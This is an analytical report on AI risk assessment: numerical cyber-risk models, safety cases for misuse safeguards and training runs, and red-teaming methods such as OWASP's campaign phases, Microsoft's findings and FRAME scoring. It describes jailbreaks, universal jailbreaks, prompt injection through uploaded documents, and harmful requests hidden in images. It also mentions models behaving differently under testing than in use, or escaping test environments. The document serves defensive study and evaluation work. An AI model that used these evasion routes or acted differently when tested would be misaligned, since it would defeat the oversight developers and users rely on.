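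Most current models assume that the factors are independent, but Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the links between factors is laborious, because five factors have ten possible links between pairs and ten factors have 45. Each estimate may also be no better than the assumption of independence it replaces.

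Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal descriptions contain just as much uncertainty and make it harder to find. Two experts who both write that AI "significantly increases" the risk of ransomware may seem to agree, but when asked for numbers, one might estimate $6 million a year and the other $60 million. If their worksheets show the same attempts per attacker, success rate and damage per successful attack, but one assumes 50 attackers and the other 500, they can start by looking for evidence of how many ransomware gangs are active.

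This reply is convincing as long as people use the numbers to find such disagreements. It doesn't justify citing the $6 million estimate in a release decision without its range. With a range from $700,000 to $54 million, people can judge whether the damage is likely to reach $1 billion, but not whether it will exceed $10 million.

A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate than using SaferAI's formula. If an attack is very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and if companies lose enough money, they will improve their defences. An expert estimating the total can allow for both effects, but the formula includes neither. The critic adds that if experts agree on every step and still disagree on the total, a formula chosen by the organisers only hides their disagreement.

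SaferAI's team answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that without a shared breakdown each expert may have a different scenario in mind. They acknowledged that they had not compared the two approaches and said they would like to use both. This seems best, because if the experts' direct estimate is ten times the calculated one, either the experts have overlooked something or the formula has left something out, and the team can try to find out which.

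Some conclusions hold even if the total is badly wrong. In the example with working safeguards, better backups that halve the damage per attack would save $1.4 million a year, while making the safeguards perfect would save $0.8 million. Backups would save more whether there are 50 attackers or 500, because the number of attackers multiplies both savings equally. But if AI made each attacker ten times as damaging, instead of three times, perfect safeguards would save more than backups. It is therefore more useful here to study how AI affects each attacker than how many attackers there are.

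### Checking estimates against real events

An insurer can compare its model of flood risk with records of past floods. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues concluded that AI risk modelling has no such check, because the catastrophes it is meant to anticipate have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. SaferAI has not yet compared its cyber models with incident data, though it plans to.

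Real cyberattacks are hard to use as a test of numerical risk models, because sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused and incident records often don't show what AI contributed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on a report by the telecoms company Verizon that counted 1,300 confirmed breaches in financial services, 50 of them at large organisations. The framework counts an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way, so a gang that used AI only to correct its spelling is in the same category as one that couldn't have attacked without it. As criminals start to use AI routinely, it will also be harder to find attacks without AI for comparison.

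In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make errors visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers know they have to review it. But SaferAI's cyber models assume that defences stay the same as AI improves. If damage stays flat, the model may be wrong, or companies may have strengthened their defences, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

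Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested parts of the method in *Scalable Delphi* by checking whether simulated experts can predict known results. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the simulated experts the other systems' scores and asked for the missing one. With two leading models playing the experts, the predictions were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other scores was used as the prediction. The experts' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. This is good evidence that simulated experts can predict benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that they can predict criminals' behaviour.

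Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions with other language models and found a mistake that would probably have gone unnoticed in a purely verbal assessment. The simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were lower than the figure for attackers without AI. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates were within 6% of the human experts' median. The same misreading might explain some of the gap in SaferAI's own comparison, which used a different model.

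Controlled trials can test other parts of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing risk models with studies that measure how much better novice hackers do with unrestricted access to an AI. For the invented ransomware gangs, such a trial could show whether AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, but not how many people would decide to become attackers once that help was available.

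## Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a trial shows that novices with an AI model's help can break into one practice network in ten. The developer can't decide whether to release the model from that figure alone. The safety case also has to explain how the practice networks compare with real ones, why the safeguards will hold and why the remaining risk is acceptable. People who favour the method think the developer should have to make this argument, and that a test result counts as evidence only if it supports a claim in the argument.

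A safety case must list each test result under the claim it is meant to support, so a reader can see which claims have good evidence and which have none. Otherwise, a developer could publish a hundred test results without stating what any of them is supposed to show.

### From British reactors to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator must argue that its plant meets them. Fixed rules work for familiar kinds of plant, but an unusual reactor may have hazards the rules don't cover. Britain brought in safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992, and the method has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The UL 4600 standard for driverless vehicles also requires a safety case.

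Few detailed rules govern AI, and the technology changes quickly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage developers of the most capable general-purpose models to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year.

Whoever writes a safety case first has to decide what the system is. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes this as drawing a boundary. If the boundary is too narrow, the writer misses risks she is responsible for, and if it is too wide, she has to answer for things she can't control. For the bank's chat assistant, a narrow boundary might leave out the staff who approve large transfers, so nobody would examine whether they click "approve" without reading.

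### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The top claim in the bank's safety case might be that the assistant doesn't expose customers to an unacceptable risk of fraud. This is too broad to test, so the author splits it into narrower claims, such as "nobody can use the assistant to see another customer's account". Her evidence for that claim is that a red team tried to do this for two weeks and failed.

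The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here it could be that the red team was at least as skilled as the likely thieves, that it attacked the same version customers use, and that a thief would give up in less than two weeks. Some authors leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which evidence alone supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, so a reader who doubts the claim has no reasoning to check.

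A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. One defeater for the bank is that the red team tested the system only in English. The author can respond by testing it in other languages, changing it to accept only English, or weakening the claim. If she can do none of these, she has to record the doubt so that whoever decides on the release can consider it.

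Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The usual style is Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example for a chat assistant. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below a limit, because it can't make the simplest kind of safety case, that the model lacks the ability to do harm.

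The threat model is a person acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, identity checks and account bans. The developer also runs a bug bounty and fixes newly found weaknesses every 24 hours.

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model would be) and records how long each person takes. This produces a curve for each team member, showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

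Banning testers would disrupt this measurement, because a tester without an account can't look for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for methods that are illegal to test.

In a hypothetical example, testers need an average of 3 hours to get one request answered and would be banned after every 20 requests. If getting a new account takes 20 hours, bans add 1 hour per request, for a total of 4 hours. An attacker who needs 10 answers for each week of work then spends an extra 40 hours getting them, so a week's progress takes two weeks.

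The developer now has to convert that delay into harm. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which multiplies attempts per year, probability of success and damage per success, much as SaferAI's cyber models do. Here the probability of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. The model assumes that safeguards don't change what an attacker can achieve, only how long it takes:

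p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of answers the attacker has obtained, Q is the number of requests she makes per week with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time she needs to get past the safeguards for those r answers. Her probability of success after a given time is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. In the example, 50 answers take 5 weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 200 hours, or 5 working weeks. Her probability of success after 10 weeks with safeguards is therefore the same as after 5 weeks without them.

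Say that 20 people make an attempt each year, of whom 15 give up after 10 weeks and 5 after 20 weeks. Their probabilities of success, also invented, might be:

| | After 10 weeks | After 20 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 0.35 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 6% | 0.6 |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the unprotected assistant adds (1.5 − 0.35) × $100 million, or $115 million of damage a year. Safeguards reduce this to $25 million. A developer with a limit of $50 million could release only the protected version.

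This is more useful than an attack success rate because it accounts for how long attackers are willing to keep trying. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks left out the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and the curves are one way to estimate it.

The red team continues after release, because someone may find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request answered as if there were no safeguards. The developer commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month of learning that the risk is heading over the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, since novices need a long time to complete an attack. A month would be far too slow for harms that take only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues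 leave that problem open.

### The weakest link

In simplified form, with the invented limit, the whole argument looks like this:

- The assistant adds no more than $50 million a year to expected damage.
  - It could add more only by helping novices with this kind of attack.
  - With the safeguards and the one-month rule, this route stays under the limit.
    - The red team's results don't overstate the safeguards.
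      - The test requests resemble what attackers would ask.
      - The live safeguards work at least as well as the tested ones.
      - The testers are more skilled than the average novice, with equal resources and good reasons to succeed.
      - The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
      - The time added for bans isn't too long.
    - The uplift model doesn't understate the risk. **(Weakest link)**
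    - If the safeguards suddenly fail, the developer can act before the risk crosses the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place.

A developer can do a lot to support the claims about the red team. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of beating safeguards, paying them well for each success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. They list only expert assessment as evidence for the claim about the uplift model. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, although more people might try if an assistant could help them.

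The outcome can depend on that assumption. If 60 people make an attempt each year instead of 20, in the same proportions, the added damage triples to $75 million and the assistant exceeds the limit. The red team could not detect this increase by testing the assistant.

The developer can choose pessimistic inputs, but the safety margins multiply together. Doubling each of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added probability of success raises the estimate from $25 million to $200 million, and the developer would have to withhold an assistant whose actual risk may be well within the limit. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could "cry wolf" in this way.

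Other claims depend on details that are easy to overlook. In the example, the developer fixes weaknesses during the test every 24 hours and also after every three successful requests, which is more often than in live use. The test is still a fair guide to live use if, as the experts believe, novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, the live safeguards are weaker than the tested ones.

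Evidence can also go out of date. Clymer and colleagues supported the claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in use by arguing in 2025 that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models now more often behave differently in tests, so anyone reusing the example would need newer evidence for that claim.

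### Confidence in the parts and in the whole

Even when every claim in a safety case has evidence, its author still has to judge how confident to be in the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries out Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, on a safety case arguing that an AI model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks.

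Assurance 2.0 treats confidence as the degree of belief in a claim and expresses it as a probability, which is separate from any probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20, she can be 95% confident when she predicts sun. Similarly, an assessor might be 80% confident that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000.

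Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which had to be right. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they would have needed to be 99.3% confident in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If each of the fragment's seven parts has 95% confidence, multiplying gives only about 70% for the whole fragment (0.95⁷). A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 50, each would need about 99.3% confidence to reach the same 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, such as what attackers will do next year.

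Multiplying may also give the wrong answer, because it assumes that the parts are independent. Several claims in the misuse example depend on expert judgement, and if the same experts judged all of them, the claims may all be right or wrong together. With seven parts at 95% each, the true confidence could be as high as 95% if all the doubts are about the same possible mistake. It could be as low as 65% if no two parts could be wrong at once, because the seven doubts of 5% would then add up to 35%. None of these figures accounts for necessary claims missing from the safety case.

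A second argument for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The gain is much smaller if both rely on the same red team, because a flaw the team misses can undermine both.

The author can also make a weaker claim. She might have little confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, but a lot of confidence that the probability of a loss above $1 billion is under 2%. The weaker claim is usually more honest, but the developer must then defend a 2% chance of such a loss as acceptable.

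Barrett and colleagues used simulated experts, as SaferAI did, to estimate confidence in the individual parts, partly because outsiders can repeat the procedure more easily. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain but still recommend the exercise because looking for doubts improves the safety case. Developers also have to decide for themselves how much confidence is enough, because AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262's levels of rigour.

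### Tests at release or decisions throughout development

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre for safety assurance research, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases tend to present a finished model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. In aviation, they point out, an engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step.

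Established practice starts with a hazard analysis. The safety case then grows as each hazard is treated, from the first designs until the system goes out of service. A named person decides whether to accept the residual risk.

Feakins and colleagues consider a model that might help people make weapons. The training dataset is too big for the developer to remove everything dangerous, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as more flattery of users.

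The criticism applies only partly to the example from Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer keeps testing and fixing the safeguards after release. But the example contains almost nothing about earlier decisions. If the developer had removed the most dangerous papers from the training data, this would appear in the argument only as lower scores on capability tests.

Developers have to rely on tests because they can't calculate how much less a model will know if 10,000 particular papers are left out of its training data, the way an engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker propeller blade will be. Design decisions are therefore weaker evidence for a learned system than for an engine. They are still worth including because they can fail for different reasons than tests do. If capability tests missed an ability because of poor prompts, the omission of the papers would still be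 a reason to think that the ability is limited.

Established practice also offers less guidance on misuse than on accidents. Long, a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, notes that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use, under conditions the system was designed for. An attacker can use the system in unintended ways and under other conditions.

They also recommend the British principle of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The company may stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They offer this as a way to handle existential catastrophe, where the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability would dominate the assessment. But if the severity really were infinite, no effort would be disproportionate and the company could never stop, so the principle helps only after someone has put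 a finite value on the catastrophe.

### The charge of confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues discuss two versions of this worry. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that, under a 1997 British military standard, evaluators can stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling safety case.

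Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case used only to rubber-stamp a decision, and "shelf-ware" for one that nobody consults afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that military engineers keep re-evaluating a system until they retire it. They question Bowen and colleagues' reading of the standard. They may be right about good practice, but the critics worry about what a company will write when it has already spent heavily on a model and wants to release it.

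A more practical reply is to appoint people to attack the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Another proposal is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a weak argument against trying the two together.

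Collecting evidence without a safety case wouldn't remove the bias either. A developer can also pick favourable results for an ordinary test report, and the gaps may be harder to spot because the report has no list of claims to check the results against.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, move the argument to an earlier stage. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. In these runs, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI is concerned that the model could learn to misbehave, or break out of its test environment, before anyone considers releasing it.

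卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the requirements in more detail. The developer must document how it trains the model to behave and how it isolates and monitors the model. Another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

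Red teams continually test the isolated environment for security flaws. OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case's argument, and the company publishes its findings after a serious incident.

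The dissent report directly addresses the charge of confirmation bias, and starting before release partly meets what Feakins and colleagues want. But executives hold the vetoes, and their company loses time and money whenever they use them. OpenAI also concedes that its documents may fall short of real safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

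In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that even a stricter system would work. Under the proposal Westover considers, a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. One objection is that checks on release come too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem because they apply during training.

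Westover also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors would end up approving weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. This objection is convincing for models that might hide their own goals, but less so for misuse by novices, because the developer can at least measure how hard the safeguards are to get past.

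### Adversarial tests as evidence and as a search for defeaters

Clymer and colleagues use a red team to measure effort. The testers work through a fixed set of requests while the developer records their hours, and the safeguards change only through routine fixes so that the hours stay comparable. The testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. If they get no requests answered, the result supports the safety claim only to the extent that they had a real chance of succeeding.

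Challengers looking for defeaters can ignore the fixed set. They can attack the argument as well as the assistant, for example by asking whether the experts left out a kind of request that attackers would need, or whether the deployed filters match the tested ones. They don't need to resemble typical attackers, because one good counterexample is enough to make the developer revise a claim.

The importance of a defeater depends on its effect on the top claim. In the invented example, a challenger might discover that borrowing a relative's identity gets her a new account in 1 hour instead of 20. Each answer then takes 3.05 hours instead of 4. If the probability of success rises steadily between the figures already given, the added damage increases from $25 million to about $37 million, which is still under the limit. If she finds a universal jailbreak instead, the safeguards cause almost no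 delay and the added damage approaches $115 million.

The developer should obviously deal with the jailbreak first. In less obvious cases, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, by how likely they are to prove correct, and by how much work they would take to resolve.

Using a red team's findings to improve safeguards can make that team's later tests a less reliable measure of them. When the team finds an attack, the developer wants to train the assistant to resist it. The same testers will then need more hours to succeed, and the safeguards will look stronger, even if someone with a different approach would get through as quickly as before. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the developer train on the red team's requests only through the routine fixes that attackers would also face. After a larger repair, the developer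 needs new testers who haven't already shown it their methods.

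## Adversarial testing as a search for failures

A safety case treats the hours a red team needs to break a system as a measurement. Many computer security specialists think the purpose of red teaming is instead to find failures that nobody had listed and get them fixed. If a tester gets another customer's account details out of a bank's chat assistant, the bank should close the leak, however often thieves would have used it. They also doubt that anyone could know how often that would be, because thieves look at the defences before they choose an attack.

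### Why attacks have no fixed frequency

Security analysts often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises the use of this formula for terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors.

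Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter on the bank's assistant is off for maintenance one day in ten. Thieves attack on one day in ten, and they succeed only when the filter is off. The formula gives:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or a successful attack on 1% of days

But thieves who have noticed the maintenance schedule will attack on exactly those days and succeed on 10% of all days. Suppose that fraudulent e-mails reach the bank's staff on 20% of days and work 20% of the time, whatever the day, so they succeed on 4% of days. If each success costs the same, the formula ranks the e-mails above the assistant, even though the assistant is the bigger problem. Every input was correct, so better data on each factor would not have helped.

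An attacker can also make a risk assessment wrong by reacting to it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, which probably won't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which the defender had ranked as less likely than the top two.

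That example needs an attacker who has seen the assessment, and a bank can keep its assessment secret. Another of their examples doesn't depend on a leak. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. The expected number of lives saved is then:

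- Protecting against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Protecting partly against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were right, but the attacker knew more by the time of the attack. Chat assistants are especially vulnerable to this problem because anyone with an account can practise on them before a real attack.

Ezell, one of the researchers Brown and Cox criticised, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They recommend listing the attack probabilities that the defender can't rule out and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case. Cox alternatively suggests predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and using those predictions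 to choose one.

Both proposals still use probabilities. The argument rules out treating the chance of an attack as a fixed frequency, like the frequency of low sun, but it doesn't rule out numbers. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, keep a step for estimating the likelihood of attack and try to model how attackers shift as defences change. Such models may not work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found the three-factor framework suitable for organising information, but it judged the department's methods for risks other than natural disasters inadequate for decisions because nobody had tested their validity.

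### When one failure is enough

The other half of the security argument is that a single reproducible failure justifies a repair. An engineer can fix a flaw without estimating how many criminals would have found it. Companies already spend a lot of money on reports of such flaws. Microsoft paid outside researchers more than $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*.

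The principle suits ordinary software better than language models. Drawing on their experience on Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that security flaws in traditional software are usually reproducible and explainable. But when a prompt draws a harmful answer from a model, the testers may not know how often the prompt would work again, why it worked or which similar prompts would also work. People may even disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

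Suppose a tester gets the bank's assistant to recommend an illegal tax scheme, then repeats the same request 20 times and succeeds twice more. The bank should act on this failure. But if its engineers train the assistant to refuse that request, they still won't know how many rewordings would get through, so they can't tell when the repair is finished.

Microsoft responds by alternating testing and repair over several rounds, as it did with its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to raise the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain, but don't expect to make a system unbreakable. If a theft brings in €500 and takes two hours, the thief earns €250 an hour. If repairs raise the time to 40 hours, the thief earns €12.50 an hour and may turn to something easier. The bank can therefore set a target without estimating likelihood, although the value of reaching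 it depends on how many thieves would still try.

### How a campaign runs

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, published a manual for testing generative AI on 20 October 2026. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a campaign into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft went out for comment in July. For the bank's assistant, they might look like this:

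1. **Planning.** The bank and the testers agree on goals, the skills the team needs and the rules, such as attacking only dummy accounts.
2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers study how the assistant behaves. The way it refuses a request may reveal which family of models it uses.
3. **Mapping.** They chart every route by which outsiders can influence the assistant, including documents that customers upload, and everything the assistant can reach in turn.
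4. **Exploitation.** They try attacks, such as evading the refusal training, hiding instructions in a document or corrupting the information the assistant looks up.
5. **Persistence.** They check whether an attack outlasts one conversation, for example through the assistant's memory, and whether it leads to actions that should be off limits.
6. **Impact.** They work out what data an attacker could expose and how far the damage could spread, and rate each finding on a severity scale.
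7. **Reporting.** They describe the findings so that others can reproduce them, with measures such as the attack success rate.
8. **Remediation.** Engineers fix the flaws, write rules to detect each confirmed attack and add it to a set of regression tests, which they rerun whenever the assistant changes.

The threat model belongs in the first phase. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack by the system attacked, the person the testers are imitating, the methods used, the weakness exploited and the impact. They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards, since a team that starts from its favourite techniques may find flaws that don't matter. The system's capabilities also narrow the search. For example, there is little point in disguising a request in a code that a small model can't read.

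### What Microsoft's testers reported

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Simple attacks often worked at least as well as mathematically optimised ones. One model that could read text and images usually refused harmful requests sent as text but often complied when they came inside an image.

Some of the failures had little to do with the model. In an AI video-processing application, testers found that an outdated software component could let an attacker reach internal systems. A team that attacked only the model would have missed this flaw. Other operations involved no attacker. Testers played chatbot users in distress, and they asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries, 50 times per prompt, to see which genders it depicted. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user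 triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

The team also built PyRIT, a tool that generates and runs attacks automatically, and uses it partly to estimate how likely a particular failure is. So even a team that insists red teaming isn't benchmarking will estimate how likely an attack is to work when it can repeat the attack often enough.

Microsoft's own staff wrote the paper and chose its five case studies. They don't report how many failures they found or how many the company fixed. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for the repairs. The paper is good evidence that red teams find failures a standard checklist would miss, but it doesn't show how many failures red teams miss.

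### Ranking findings without a likelihood

A team that can't fix every finding at once has to rank them. Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides for red teams, recommends attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. One advantage it lists is that analysts don't have to define a probability of attack. They compare what each attack requires with what a given type of attacker has, such as time, staff, knowledge and access. Sandia's eight levels of attacker range from individuals with a few days or weeks to organisations with hundreds of technical staff and decades to work.

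Here are three invented findings about the bank's assistant, rated by effort, access, reproducibility and impact:

| Finding | Effort | Access needed | Works | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's balance | One hour, no special skill | A customer account | 9 times in 10 | One customer's data |
| Obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded document | Two days, some skill | A customer account | 3 times in 10 | Hundreds of customers' files |
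| Gives false advice after someone alters its reference data | Three weeks, expert skill | A job at the bank | Every time | All customers |

The bank could rank one flaw above another without estimating likelihood if it were easier to exploit, needed less access, worked more often and did more damage. But here the easiest attack does the least damage. To choose between the first two, the bank has to weigh a hundredfold increase in damage against two days of skilled work. That requires a judgement about likelihood, because it depends on how many thieves have the skill and would spend the two days.

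Ratings of the effort an attack requires also go out of date. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) describes tests against live cybersecurity targets in which AI tools reduced the expertise an attacker needed but did not eliminate it. A less skilled attacker may now be able to carry out an attack that took an expert three weeks last year.

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications shows how far a ranking can depart from the frequency of incidents. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports on the 2026 edition, which ranks prompt injection first. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat planted text as instructions. According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes made up about 75% of the ranking, and data on 7,714 incidents about 25%. The practitioners may have foreseen attacks that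 criminals haven't yet adopted, or they may overrate a weakness that is easy to demonstrate. Waiting for more incidents would help settle this, but the security view aims to fix weaknesses before those incidents happen.

OWASP also makes some use of risk estimates. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* places a risk assessment after the tests. Later steps include calculating the residual risk, which requires some idea of likelihood, and retesting the system after repairs. The full list of steps also appears in a Japanese edition, *AI セキュリティテスト*.

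### FRAME and the return of likelihood

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, turn feasibility and impact into a score automatically. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about it, with one type of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. For each attack on a prepared list, FRAME then calculates:

- **Feasibility.** It multiplies the owner's answers about the conditions the attack needs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
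- **Success rate.** It averages the rates that researchers have published for similar attacks on similar systems.
- **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate.
- **Risk score.** It multiplies likelihood by impact and then by 10.

Suppose the bank also has a learned fraud detector, and that these invented attacks are the only three on the list:

| Attack | Feasibility before rescaling | After rescaling | Success rate | Impact | Score |
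|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise a payment | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Corrupt the training data | 0.05 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Copy the model | 0.005 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 0 |

Corrupting the training data ranks first. Without the rescaling, the scores would be 1.0, 0.4 and 0.04, and disguising a payment would rank first. The rescaling is meant to stop very high values from dominating, but here it swaps the top two attacks. It also gives the third attack a score of zero, although that attack is possible and has the greatest impact.

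FRAME again includes a factor called likelihood, but its estimate is closer to the chance that a chosen attacker would succeed after trying, which is the vulnerability term in the formula that Cox criticised. The score does not separately include the chance that anyone tries. If the bank uses the scores to decide what to fix, it in effect assumes that attackers are equally likely to try every attack, or that feasibility is a good enough guide to what they will try.

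The success rates may also be a poor guide to real criminal attacks. FRAME takes them from academic papers, and researchers have more reason to publish attacks that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a detector of fraudulent sites. The pages used simple tricks, such as cropping images or stretching a logo, rather than the sophisticated methods that dominate the research.

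Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real applications and found that its assessments closely matched those of experts. This agreement supports using FRAME at companies without such experts, since a rough list of plausible attacks is better than none. It doesn't show that high-scoring attacks happen more often than low-scoring ones.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

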